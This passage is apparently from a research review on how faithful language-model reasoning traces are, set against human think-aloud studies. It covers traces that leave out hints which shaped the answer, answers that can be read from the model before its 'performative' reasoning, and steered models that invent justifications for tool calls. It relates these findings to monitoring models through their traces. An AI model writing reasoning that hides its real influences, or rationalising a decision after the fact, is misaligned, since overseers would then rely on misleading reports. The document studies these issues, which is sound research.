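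Ericsson and Simon could say that the shoppers were answering a question about a choice they had already made, but a reasoning trace comes before the answer, as a think-aloud report does. A professor's opinion is also a sentence in the question, unlike the position of a stocking, so a person thinking aloud would presumably attend to it and might well mention it. Ericsson and Simon's explanation therefore doesn't, as it stands, account for why a model leaves out the hint. It would need an independent way to tell what the model is attending to.

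Nisbett and Wilson's explanation may come closer. People often write about refusing a loan because of debts and rarely because of religion, so a model trained on human text might cite debts whatever determined its decision. This would also fit the low score for the consistency hint, since having given an answer before is a weak argument for it. But this is only a guess, and it fits the professor hint's low score less well, because people often cite experts.

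### What an incomplete trace is worth

A trace that leaves out one influence can still provide useful information about the rest, just as a loan officer's notes would be worth reading even if they never mentioned the officer's bad mood. Bowen Baker and colleagues argued in 2025 that incomplete traces can help people monitor models, as long as they tend to reveal the behaviour that matters.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether models' explanations are informative in this sense. Other models predicted a model's behaviour with and without its explanation. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Explanations that gave only the reasons anyone would expect should have added little to what the predictors could already guess. The study mainly concerns explanations written for users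 rather than reasoning traces, but a further check with traces led to the same conclusion.

This is good evidence against dismissing explanations altogether. But even the best explanations left about two thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected, and an explanation can improve predictions on average without mentioning the one factor someone is worried about.

A reader may also credit the trace for a result that didn't depend on it. In another part of their study, Li and colleagues gave a model the question, the trace, the final answer and the correct answer, and asked it to identify which of 22 responses an expert's endorsement had changed. It got all 22 right, but a simple rule based only on the final answer would have too.

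Ericsson and Simon quote a 1945 remark by the psychologist Karl Duncker that a think-aloud protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". The same caution about omissions applies to models, whatever the reason they leave something out. If a test has shown that a model nearly always mentions a certain kind of hint when it affects the answer, a trace that doesn't mention the hint is some evidence that it had no effect. But we don't know how often a model mentions an untested factor, so when its reasoning about a loan doesn't mention the applicant's religion, the only way to find out whether religion mattered is to change it and ask again.

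## Answers that can be read from a model before its reasoning is written

Psychologists generally trust what people say during a task more than what they say about it afterwards, when they have forgotten some steps and may fill the gaps with whatever seems likely. (Ericsson and Simon also accept reports that people give immediately after a task of a few seconds, when they have had little time to forget.)

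A reasoning trace is not necessarily more trustworthy than a later explanation just because it comes before the answer. People can also talk at length before announcing a decision they have already made. An interviewer who decides to reject a candidate in the first minute may still ask all the remaining questions, and the transcript would show the verdict last. With a model, researchers can look for the answer inside the network before the text states it.

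### Finding the answer early

One tool for this is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. The probe takes the list of numbers that one layer computes at one token, *x*, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x)$$

Here *w* is the list of weights, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers run the model on many questions and record both *x* at a chosen position, such as the last token before the reasoning starts, and the model's final answer. They adjust the weights until the probe predicts those answers, then test it on new questions. They often score it by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives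 1.

The other tool is *forced answering*, which repeats Lanham and colleagues' truncation test at many points in a trace. The researcher stops the model, adds the end-of-reasoning marker and the opening words of an answer, and records the probability of each option. Forced answering requires no training, but it puts the model in an unusual situation. A probe avoids that problem, but it can detect information that the model never uses.

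### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared both tools with what a reader could tell from the text. They studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The reader was another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It saw the trace up to a certain point and had to infer which option the reasoning model would choose, without solving the question itself. It could also reply that the text did not yet show a preference.

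Ordinary linear probes predicted R1's answers to the MMLU questions only 32% of the time, when chance was about 28%, probably because no single token reliably carries the answer in the middle of a long trace. Boppana and colleagues therefore used an *attention probe*, which learns which earlier tokens to draw on and combines their activations. It was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. The same kind of probe did no better than chance when trained on random answers, so it was not solving the questions itself.

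On MMLU, the attention probe and forced answering predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, while the reader could not predict it until later. On GPQA, all three measures started much lower, and for R1 they rose together. The table shows the differences between the rates of improvement. A value near 0 means the text revealed the answer about as fast as it became available inside the model.

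| Model | Questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU (easier) | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA (harder) | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU (easier) | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA (harder) | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For GPT-OSS, harder questions reduced the gap by about half but did not close it. The size of the gaps also depends on the reader, which was told to be cautious. But the reader had the same instructions for both sets of questions, so its caution does not easily explain why R1's gap nearly vanished on the harder set. Boppana and colleagues trained the probes only on MMLU, which could make them miss early answers on GPQA. However, forced answering does not depend on that training, and it shows the same pattern.

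Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when a model writes as if it were still deliberating, although it is already confident of its answer. One example was a question about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B more than 90% from the start, and its reading stayed the same while R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues explain that developers train these models mainly to get answers right, which does little to encourage them to be brief or to state their confidence early.

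How easy a question is also depends on the model. When R1 answered the MMLU questions, the answer could be read with the probe early in the trace. For a version with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

Remarks such as "wait" and "actually" had some connection to the probe's readings. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end. R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation in 2.0% of steps in those traces, compared with 4.5% in the rest. Boppana and colleagues say that such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts, but that phrase overstates a difference of about two to one. They found no consistent order between the remark and the internal shift across models and question sets.

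### Decisions to use a tool

A model may also have to decide whether to use a tool the user has provided, for example to look up the weather. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tried to read this decision before the reasoning began. They used two smaller reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. In their two tests, When2Call and BFCL, some requests need a tool and others cannot be met with the tools available.

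A linear probe on the last token before the reasoning predicted whether the model would call a tool, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both tests. The AUC dropped early in the trace, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that it dropped because reasoning introduces uncertainty. The drop might also be an artifact of probing single tokens, since Boppana and colleagues found that it is hard to read an answer from single tokens in the middle of a trace.

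Prediction alone doesn't show that the model has decided anything. If the prompt lists no suitable tool, a probe could detect that and correctly predict that the model won't call one. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore intervened. They averaged the activations before reasoning over cases where the model called a tool ($\mu_+$) and cases where it did not ($\mu_-$), and added a multiple of the difference to the activations *h* while the model ran:

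$$h' = h + \alpha(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Researchers call this *steering*. A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative α pushes it away. According to the abstract, steering flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The table gives the results for the strongest steering, and each figure is based on 100 examples.

| Model | Test | Tool call abandoned | Tool call added |
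|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped nothing, so the effect was not due to disturbance in general.

When steering changed the model's decision, the written reasoning usually supported the new decision. One user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it could not play music. With steering, it wrote the same thing, then concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. Two other models classified how each steered response differed from the original. They agreed on 58 of the tool calls that steering added for Qwen on When2Call, and in 53 of those the steered text justified the call with invented facts, default values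 or user intentions. When steering made Qwen abandon a tool call, the most common change in the text was longer hesitation.

These traces show that a model can produce plausible reasons for a decision that an experimenter pushed it into. They are weaker evidence that the model normally decides before reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the steering direction from activations before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model wrote its reasoning and its decision. Steering could have changed the decision directly or by changing the reasoning text. Qwen also flipped its decision more often with reasoning on than off (62% against 29% for added tool calls on When2Call). If the decision were already complete before the reasoning, turning reasoning on should not make it so much easier to change.

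Other decisions seem to form as the reasoning is written. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that can act or abstain, and compared a probe with a baseline that used only the text. The baseline had an AUC of 0.63. The probe was still no better than that three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but it reached 0.976 by the end. However, the probe's final score may only reflect what the model has just written.

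### First guesses and settled answers

A probe may detect an answer that later text could still overturn. In an example from Boppana and colleagues, R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python code. The probe predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, with confidence rising to 90%. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. If the researchers had looked only at the earlier steps, they could have mistaken the Python 2 answer for a settled one.

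Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, provide more systematic evidence. They probed five small chat models just before the models began to reason about yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement about history contained an anachronism. The probe predicted the final answers almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.988), and writing out the reasoning did little to improve accuracy in most of the models. Yet when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

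On the logic task, where reasoning tended to help most, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88. This agrees with the difference between easy and hard questions in *Reasoning Theater*. Cox and colleagues also steered answers. They applied the change throughout both the text and the answer, which raises the same difficulty. In the one reasoning model they tried, steering rarely changed the answer.

Forcing a model to answer repeatedly as it reasons can show whether an early guess lasts. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and almost never when the task was to choose a tool. But on multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer changed and soon changed back about three times per trace, so a single forced answer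 is a noisy measurement.

How researchers define the moment of commitment also matters. Suppose a model's forced answers run B, C, C, B, and its final answer is B. The forced answer first matches the final answer at the first step, but last changes at the fourth. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) uses the first match and finds that, across five models, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens come after it. Some of those tokens may have led the model away from its answer and back. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses the first point at which a forced answer is correct, and cautions that a trace with no such point is not necessarily faithful.

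In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) define the boundary as the sentence that most raises the model's confidence in its favoured answer. If $p_i$ is the probability of that answer after sentence *i*, the boundary is where $p_i - p_{i-1}$ is largest. In GPT-OSS 20B, this jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. Before the boundary, the model often favoured other answers, with an average probability of 0.69, and then dropped them. After it, the model gave its final answer when forced to answer early. This is good evidence that the text before the boundary contributed to the final answer, though they had excluded questions that the models could answer correctly without reasoning.

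They then changed numbers on either side of the boundary in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to hard mathematics problems. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

| Numbers altered | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison somewhat understates the later text's influence, because Scalena and colleagues left all the earlier working intact for the model to use when they altered the later text. Altering half the later numbers still changed 28% of the answers, so the later text has some causal influence. Some of it may be checking, which leaves the answer unchanged when there is no mistake but might have changed it if there had been one.

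### Reading the next word

A probe can also mistake a word that the model is about to write for its final answer. Suppose a model is working out which of five people owns a dog and is about to write "Could it be Ann?" Its activations must contain the information that produces the word "Ann", even if the model will rule her out in the next sentence.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this by training two probes on the same positions, each just before the model named a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. For Qwen3.5-4B on artificial logic puzzles, one probe correctly predicted the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time. The other correctly predicted the model's final answer 22.1% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also finds little foresight on some tasks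 of this kind. When a model had to work through a row of digits to find their parity, the exact answer became readable only one step before the end, though other tasks showed rough early signals.

Han and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions. The probe for the final answer did much better than the probe for the next option, and it did well even before the trace had mentioned any option. When the model was going to answer wrongly, the probe predicted its wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5%, so it was tracking the model's choice rather than the correct answer. This supports Boppana and colleagues' interpretation of their MMLU results, though it does not show that the choice was final. The two experiments differed in model, task and probe, and an attempt to find out which difference mattered failed because some probes did not train properly.

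### Restating the rule for models

People report their thoughts more reliably during a task than afterwards because the thoughts are still in short-term memory. The position of a sentence in a model's reasoning trace does not show when its content became available. The model may write "so it must be B" at the end of a page when B was available before the first line. A model that explains itself afterwards still has access to its trace if the trace is in its input. Its explanation can be wrong, but forgetting, the usual reason to distrust people's late reports, does not apply.

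Researchers therefore have to check, for each model and kind of question, whether the model reaches its answer before or after it writes the reasoning. If forced answers keep changing until a certain step, and altering that step changes the final answer as its content implies, the text up to that step probably helped produce the answer. The small models that Garcia interrupted after one step rarely had the answer yet, so their reasoning passes the first of these tests. If the model gives the same answer before the first sentence of the trace and after the last, the trace may still contain a correct argument for that answer, but the fact that the argument was written before the final answer is no reason to think it produced it.

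Difficulty is only a rough guide to which case to expect. In Scalena and colleagues' experiments, the type of model mattered more. Gemma 4 often reached its final answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on seven tests. At each step, they checked whether the correct answer had become likely inside the model and whether it had appeared in the text. The two checks gave the same result on 61.9% of steps. Agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy most, which is the opposite of what the rule about difficulty suggests. One planning test accounts for much of that correlation, and the method treats a model that has settled on a wrong answer as undecided. Still, a trace can evidently help a model reach the right answer without showing when the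 model reached it.

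## Human and model transcripts of the same problems

One problem described a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts but is attentive in person and active on social media. The task was to explain the friend's behavior and decide what to do about it. One person who thought aloud about the problem attributed the behavior to different communication styles and added, "I think the reason it hurts is because timely texting is important to me." A model, Olmo-3-7B, began, "Okay, so I need to figure out what's going on with this friend", and reached the same diagnosis. It used 744 words, compared with the person's 285, and wrote about the situation as an outsider would.

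Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, collected human and model transcripts of the same problems. They wrote 30 problems that need no special knowledge. Ten are calculations set in a story, ten ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, like the texting problem, and ten are cases with several parties and no clear goal. They recruited 240 people online, who thought aloud over up to 13 problems each, and software transcribed the recordings. After discarding 19 transcripts that were almost empty or not in English, they had 1,346 from 236 people. Fifteen reasoning models solved each problem once, giving 450 traces. More than half of these models were trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, so the 15 are not fully independent of one another.

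### One coding scheme for both

Li and colleagues coded every transcript for 28 elements in four groups. Four elements are properties of sound reasoning, such as consistency between steps. Five are ways of managing one's own thinking, such as judging whether one can solve the problem. Seven are ways of arranging information, such as by cause or by time, and twelve are operations such as checking a step or working backwards from the goal. For each element, GPT-4.1 marked the passages that showed it and scored the transcript 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present). Li and colleagues had refined the model's instructions using a pilot set of transcripts that two people had also coded.

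A longer text has room for more elements, and the model traces were longer (a median of 475 words against 326). Li and colleagues therefore adjusted each score *s* for the number of words *w*:

$$s' = s \times \frac{\log 368}{\log w}$$

Here 368 is the median length of all the transcripts. On the texting problem, a full score of 2 becomes 2.09 for the person and 1.79 for the model. This correction is mild given that the model's transcript is 2.6 times as long as the person's, so length may still explain some of the differences.

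Every element that people used also appeared in the model traces, and 25 of the 28 scored higher there than in the human transcripts. The table shows average scores for six elements. The last two columns give the average for right answers minus the average for wrong ones.

| Element | People | Models | People, right minus wrong | Models, right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps are consistent | 1.32 | 1.90 | +0.79 | +0.17 |
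| Reasons from known facts towards the goal | 1.11 | 1.69 | +0.86 | +0.54 |
| Checks individual steps | 0.41 | 0.67 | +0.24 | +0.58 |
| Assesses overall progress | 0.61 | 0.94 | +0.13 | +0.60 |
| Assesses own knowledge or ability | 0.86 | 0.80 | −0.06 | +0.33 |
| Considers own circumstances and other people | 0.62 | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.08 |

People's transcripts were much less consistent when they got the answer wrong, while model traces were consistent almost regardless of whether the answer was right. Li and colleagues suggest that people speak less consistently when their reasoning fails, whereas models may write consistent text by default. If so, someone who has learned from human transcripts to trust consistent ones will trust too many model traces.

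The grading may also have contributed to the gap. GPT-4.1 both scored the transcripts for consistency and judged whether the answers were right. When a problem had no checkable answer, it compared the person's rambling speech with a polished response from Claude Sonnet 4.5. It may have marked some people down for how they talked, which would make incoherence look like a better sign of failure than it is.

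People also devoted a larger share of their transcript to managing their own thinking when they got a problem wrong (25%) than when they got it right (17%). Some of those who got it wrong said they were not good at this type of problem. But the score for such self-assessment was only slightly higher in wrong transcripts (0.88 against 0.82), so its share was larger mainly because those transcripts contained less of everything else.

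For models, a lack of checking was a better warning sign. The score for checking steps averaged 0.79 in correct traces and 0.21 in wrong ones. But the averages imply only about 90 wrong model traces, and the type of problem could account for part of the difference. Models' checking score was 0.76 lower on the open-ended cases than on the story problems, while people's was only 0.16 lower. If models also got more of the open-ended cases wrong, checking would correlate with correct answers even if it did nothing to produce them.

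This drop in checking may come from training on problems whose answers a program can verify, where checking helps. An opinion about a friendship can't be recomputed like the answer to a story problem. People tracked their goals and their own limits slightly more on the open-ended cases than on the story problems, while models tracked theirs less.

### GPT-4.1 in the role of a student

Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, compared GPT-4.1 with 10 students who had thought aloud while doing chemistry calculations in a tutoring program. The recordings contained 630 remarks. For each one, Borchers and colleagues told the model to act as a novice student and write the student's next remark. GPT-4.1 was imitating a student, not solving the problem itself, so its output is not a reasoning trace.

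GPT-4.1 imitated the students poorly. Its continuations were much longer than the students' remarks and had more elaborate sentences. After one student said "Two atoms", it continued, "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step", and went through the whole solution. When a student asked for the second hint, it again explained how to solve the problem.

Borchers and colleagues also measured how similar the continuations were in meaning to what the students actually said. They used a language model to turn each remark into a list of numbers, and compared two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and around 0 if they are unrelated. The average similarity for GPT-4.1 was 0.16, rising to 0.19 when the model also saw the problem, the student's entries and the tutor's feedback. These figures are low, but it is hard to judge how low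 without comparing two students at the same step, since nobody could reliably guess that a student would say "Two atoms".

The results on coherence are easier to interpret. GPT-4.1's continuations were much more similar to what came just before than the students' own next remarks were. The difference in similarity was 0.22, and it doubled to 0.44 when the model had more context. The added context therefore brought the continuations slightly closer to the students' remarks in meaning but made their flow even less like a student's. A much smaller model, WizardLM-2-7B, showed the same pattern.

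GPT-4.1 also overestimated how well the students would do. They got about 36% of their steps right, while its predictions averaged 69%, or 83% with more context. Borchers and colleagues think that models learn mostly from expert solutions, which leave out hesitation and misunderstanding, and that models lack the limited memory that makes people break off mid-sentence. Either difference could explain the fluent style, but that wouldn't establish whether GPT-4.1 follows the steps it writes when it solves a problem itself.

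### Turning a transcript into a search graph

A narrower task lets researchers code individual moves instead of general features of the reasoning. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, used the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. They had 640 people think aloud over ten puzzles each, with three minutes per puzzle. They dropped more than a fifth of the trials, mostly because people said nothing relevant, and kept 4,947 transcripts from 541 people.

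They coded each transcript as a *search graph*. A point in the graph is the set of numbers the player has available, and an arrow is an operation that turns one set into another. If the player names numbers they would like to reach on the way to 24, the coder treats these as a subgoal and draws an arrow from 24 back to it.

Suppose the numbers are 3, 4, 7 and 11, and a player says the following:

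| Words | Arrow in the graph |
|---|---|
| "Eleven plus seven, 18" | {3, 4, 7, 11} → {3, 4, 18} |
| "Plus three, 21. No" | {3, 4, 18} → {4, 21} |
| "Can I get 3 and 8?" | {24} → {3, 8}, a subgoal |
| "Eleven minus seven is 4" | {3, 4, 7, 11} → {3, 4, 4} |
| "Plus the other four, 8" | {3, 4, 4} → {3, 8} |
| "Times three" | {3, 8} → {24} |

The player never mentions going back to the original four numbers after "No". The coder infers this step, because otherwise there would be no 11 to subtract from. Some remarks cannot be placed in the graph, such as a general feeling that the solution must involve multiplication.

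Wurgaft and colleagues had language models code the transcripts by writing short programs that build the graphs. To check the models' coding, two of the researchers coded 50 transcripts by hand. They measured disagreement by counting the changes needed to turn one graph into the other and dividing by the graphs' size. The graph above has six points and six arrows. If a second coder missed the step to 21, the graphs would differ by one point and one arrow, a distance of 2/12, or about 0.17.

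The models agreed with the human coders less than the coders agreed with each other, but the best model came fairly close. Hand-coding the 50 transcripts took each researcher more than eight hours on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded all 4,947 in under two hours for $74.

From 3, 4 and 18, the imaginary player could have made 24 by dividing 18 by 3 and multiplying by 4. Real players often overlooked division too. They solved 20% of the puzzles that require it and 59% of the others. Among those who failed a division puzzle, 47% had graphs that showed no attempt to divide. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that people often fail because an operation doesn't occur to them. That is probably right, although someone could think of dividing and reject it without saying so.

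The study also had a silent control group of 60 people. Those who thought aloud took a little longer than the silent group (125 seconds against 118) and solved slightly fewer puzzles (49% against 53%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance). The same puzzles were hard for both groups, so there was no sign that talking had changed how people searched.

### Predicting what people choose

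A search graph can accurately summarise what someone said without explaining well what they thought. One way to test human reports is to see whether they help predict behaviour. If someone comparing two gambles says they hate the idea of ending up with nothing, they should tend to choose the safer one.

Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2025), in *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, used 44,038 transcripts of people thinking aloud, each paired with a risky choice. Language models given the transcripts predicted the choices more accurately than classic cognitive models and neural networks did. This is evidence that the transcripts contain information about people's choices. But some of that information may be about the outcome rather than the reasons, because a person who says "I'd rather have the safe money" has practically stated their choice.

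Predicting the same person's other choices is harder. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, attempted this with 72 people who each made 19 choices. A language model wrote small programs that might describe how a given person decides, and kept trying to improve on the best one. In one condition the researchers gave it only some of the person's choices, and in the other they also gave it what the person had said. They then scored the programs on ten choices withheld from the model.

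The programs found with the transcripts fitted these ten choices better on average, and for 43 of the 72 people. The search also used the ten choices to pick the best program, which makes the fit look better than it is, but it did so both with and without the transcripts. For 50 people, adding the transcripts led to a different kind of program. Often the program found with the transcripts first combined an option's gains, losses and probabilities into one value, while the one found without them compared the two options directly. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since two searches on the same data might also find different kinds of program.

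This kind of test also suits models, as in the earlier experiments where explanations helped other models predict a model's behaviour. It has to use new cases because a trace usually ends by stating the answer, so predicting that answer from the trace proves nothing.

### Where each style comes from

People who think aloud speak in fragments because experimenters tell them not to explain themselves, and because they have little attention left for finishing sentences while they calculate. The person with the slow-texting friend sounds more like someone giving advice, perhaps because the transcript also had to contain an answer that a judge could grade.

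Models learn the style of worked solutions from ordinary text, and developers then train them on examples of reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues list three sources of these examples: people paid to write out their steps, search programs that record their operations, and other language models. When a language model produces the examples, developers often keep a trace because its final answer was right, regardless of the steps.

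Much of the style of a model's transcripts can be a deliberate choice, as DeepSeek's R1 shows. Its predecessor, R1-Zero, was trained to reason by reinforcement learning without example traces, and tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the developers wrote R1's first training examples in the first person because users find that more intuitive and engaging. They also preferred examples that started with an understanding of the problem, followed by reflection and verification. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that some of the examples were R1-Zero traces that human annotators had corrected. Later training rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced its accuracy. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) defines this reward as the proportion of words in the target language.

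Training can also make traces harder to read. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. Another model rated its traces from 0 to 4 for how complete and understandable they were, and the average on GPQA-Diamond fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Anwar and colleagues then rewarded traces that made the model's own output easier to predict, which restored 56% of the lost rating and kept 80% of the reduction in length. However, the ratings describe how the text reads. A trace could score 4 for a complete, clear argument that had little to do with how the model reached its answer.

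### What carries over from human transcripts

Researchers can apply the same coding schemes to models. A coder could draw a search graph from a model's attempt at the Game of 24 using the same rules as Wurgaft and colleagues, and the graph would correctly describe the moves in the text. Psychologists treat the moves a person says aloud as the ones they made in their head, based on the theory that people say what is in short-term memory and on evidence such as the silent control. The theory doesn't cover models. The maze models trained on swapped records found the path even though the searches they wrote out did not fit the maze they were given, so a graph of such a search would describe little beyond the text.

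A more human style wouldn't strengthen the analogy. Borchers and colleagues suggest training models on real think-aloud recordings to simulate students better. Such a model would presumably hesitate and break off more often, but it would keep track of a number as easily as before. R1-Zero's mixture of languages looks less like human thinking than R1's use of "I" does, but that is no reason to think R1-Zero made less use of what it wrote.

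Descriptions of the text can still be useful. Li and colleagues identified which elements tended to follow one another in successful model traces and turned these sequences into instructions. With the instructions, the five strongest models they tested gained 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems, while the five weakest did slightly worse across all problem types. Li and colleagues also propose using the codes to test faithfulness. A researcher could find a passage coded as checking a step, change the result of the check, and see whether the model's answer changes to match.

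## Model reasoning traces used as evidence in test construction

Test developers use think-aloud reports to find out which skills a question requires. In *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026) use language models' written steps for the same purpose. They tried their method, Reasoning-Trace Analysis, on fraction-subtraction problems.

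The method produces a *Q-matrix*, a table with a row for each question and a column for each skill. A 1 means that the question requires the skill, and a 0 means that it does not. Zhang and colleagues use four skills:

- A1: subtracting one fraction from another
- A2: simplifying
- A3: separating whole numbers from fractions, or converting improper fractions
- A4: borrowing 1 from a whole number

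The problem 4 9/12 − 2 3/12 needs no borrowing, because 9/12 is larger than 3/12, so its row is 1, 1, 1, 0.

A statistical model then combines the table with people's answers to estimate which skills each person has. DINA, one of the simplest such models, assumes that

$$P(\text{right answer}) = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if the person has every required skill} \\ g & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

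where *s* is the chance of a slip and *g* is the chance of a lucky guess. A wrong entry in the table can therefore lead to wrong conclusions about people. Experts usually fill it in with the help of think-aloud reports, ratings and committee discussions. This is slow, and they rarely record why they put a 1 in a particular cell.

### Asking for labelled steps

In Reasoning-Trace Analysis, a model solves one problem at a time and labels each step with the skill that step uses, as in "Step 1 [A4]". The prompt lists the four skills. The main study's prompt also instructs the model to use a skill label only for steps that perform the operation, and to write [Other] for steps that merely mention or check it.

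To analyze a trace, researchers first note which skills the model used, left out or only mentioned. They then build the problem's row, putting a 1 for every skill that appears in at least one label. Next, they compare this row with the experts' row. If the rows differ, they return to the trace to find out why.

Zhang and colleagues treat a trace as a claim to check against outside criteria. The table comes from the labels, so a reader can match every 1 in it to a step. This doesn't show whether the labels describe how the model got its answer.

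In Ericsson and Simon's terms, this prompt is a request to explain. The model has to classify its steps as well as write them, which would be Level 3 verbalization in a person. The prompt also mentions borrowing before the model starts. If an experimenter did that with a person, a later mention of borrowing could hardly be treated as spontaneous. Neither study had the models solve the problems without labels, so the results don't show whether labelling changed how the models solved them.

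### The same subtraction by two routes

Zhang and colleagues' main example, 4 4/12 − 2 7/12, has at least two ordinary solutions.

| | Borrowing | Improper fractions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 4 4/12 = 3 16/12 | 4 4/12 = 52/12 and 2 7/12 = 31/12 |
| Subtract | 3 16/12 − 2 7/12 = 1 9/12 | 52/12 − 31/12 = 21/12 |
| Finish | 1 9/12 = 1 3/4 | 21/12 = 1 9/12 = 1 3/4 |
| Skills | A1, A2, A3, A4 | A1, A2, A3 |

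The experts' table is based on their assumption that pupils solve the problem by borrowing. A pupil who has never learned to borrow could still solve it with improper fractions, and under DINA, the right answer would have to count as either a lucky guess or a sign that the pupil can borrow.

The written steps in a trace follow the first route if they include 16/12 and the second if they include 52/12. But a trace that gives only "1 9/12, so 1 3/4" fits both routes, much as the fragments in the multiplication example fitted two calculations. Even 16/12 shows only that the model wrote a borrowing step, which it may not have needed to reach the answer.

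### Ten altered problems

The first study tested whether the labels matched skills the researchers knew in advance. They changed one number at a time in 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 to make ten problems that still required all four skills when solved by borrowing. Four models solved each problem once, after seeing a worked example.

DeepSeek v4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.6 solved all ten problems and labelled all four skills in each. GPT-4o mini solved only five but labelled all four skills in eight. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this model uses different processes to label the operations and to solve the problem. A simpler possibility is that it attempted the right operations but made arithmetic mistakes.

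GPT-4o mini also worked in a different order. For 4 5/12 − 2 7/12, it first subtracted the fractions, got −2/12, and then borrowed, while the other models borrowed first. The table records skills but not their order, so it cannot show this difference. It also does not show when a model puts two operations under one label. On 4 3/12 − 2 7/12, GPT-4o mini borrowed in a step it had labelled as simplifying, so its row had no 1 for borrowing.

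A model that always listed all four skills would have scored perfectly on these problems. Zhang and colleagues therefore added six problems that each lacked at least one skill and ran each problem ten times per model. Each model's majority labels were right for 23 or 24 of the 24 problem-skill pairs, whereas listing every skill would have been right for 15. One error was debatable because DeepSeek usually left out fraction subtraction for 4 4/12 − 2, where the experts' convention requires it even though there is no second fraction to subtract.

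### Eleven problems and 536 test takers

The second study used 11 published problems, an experts' table and the answers of 536 people. The models solved each problem 100 times at up to three temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens). For comparison, the same models filled in the whole table 100 times under each condition without solving the problems or writing steps. In both cases, a skill counted as required if at least half the runs included it.

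The tables from the traces agreed with the experts on 80.9% of the 44 cells and the direct tables on 87.7%, a difference of three cells. The table below gives the range across temperatures.

| Model | Agreement, from traces | Agreement, direct | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.4–88.6% | 79.5% | 73.8–78.7% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 81.8% | 90.9% | 99.7–99.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.5–72.7% | 90.9% | 98.0–99.9% |
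| Kimi K2.6 | 84.1% | 93.2% | 99.5% |

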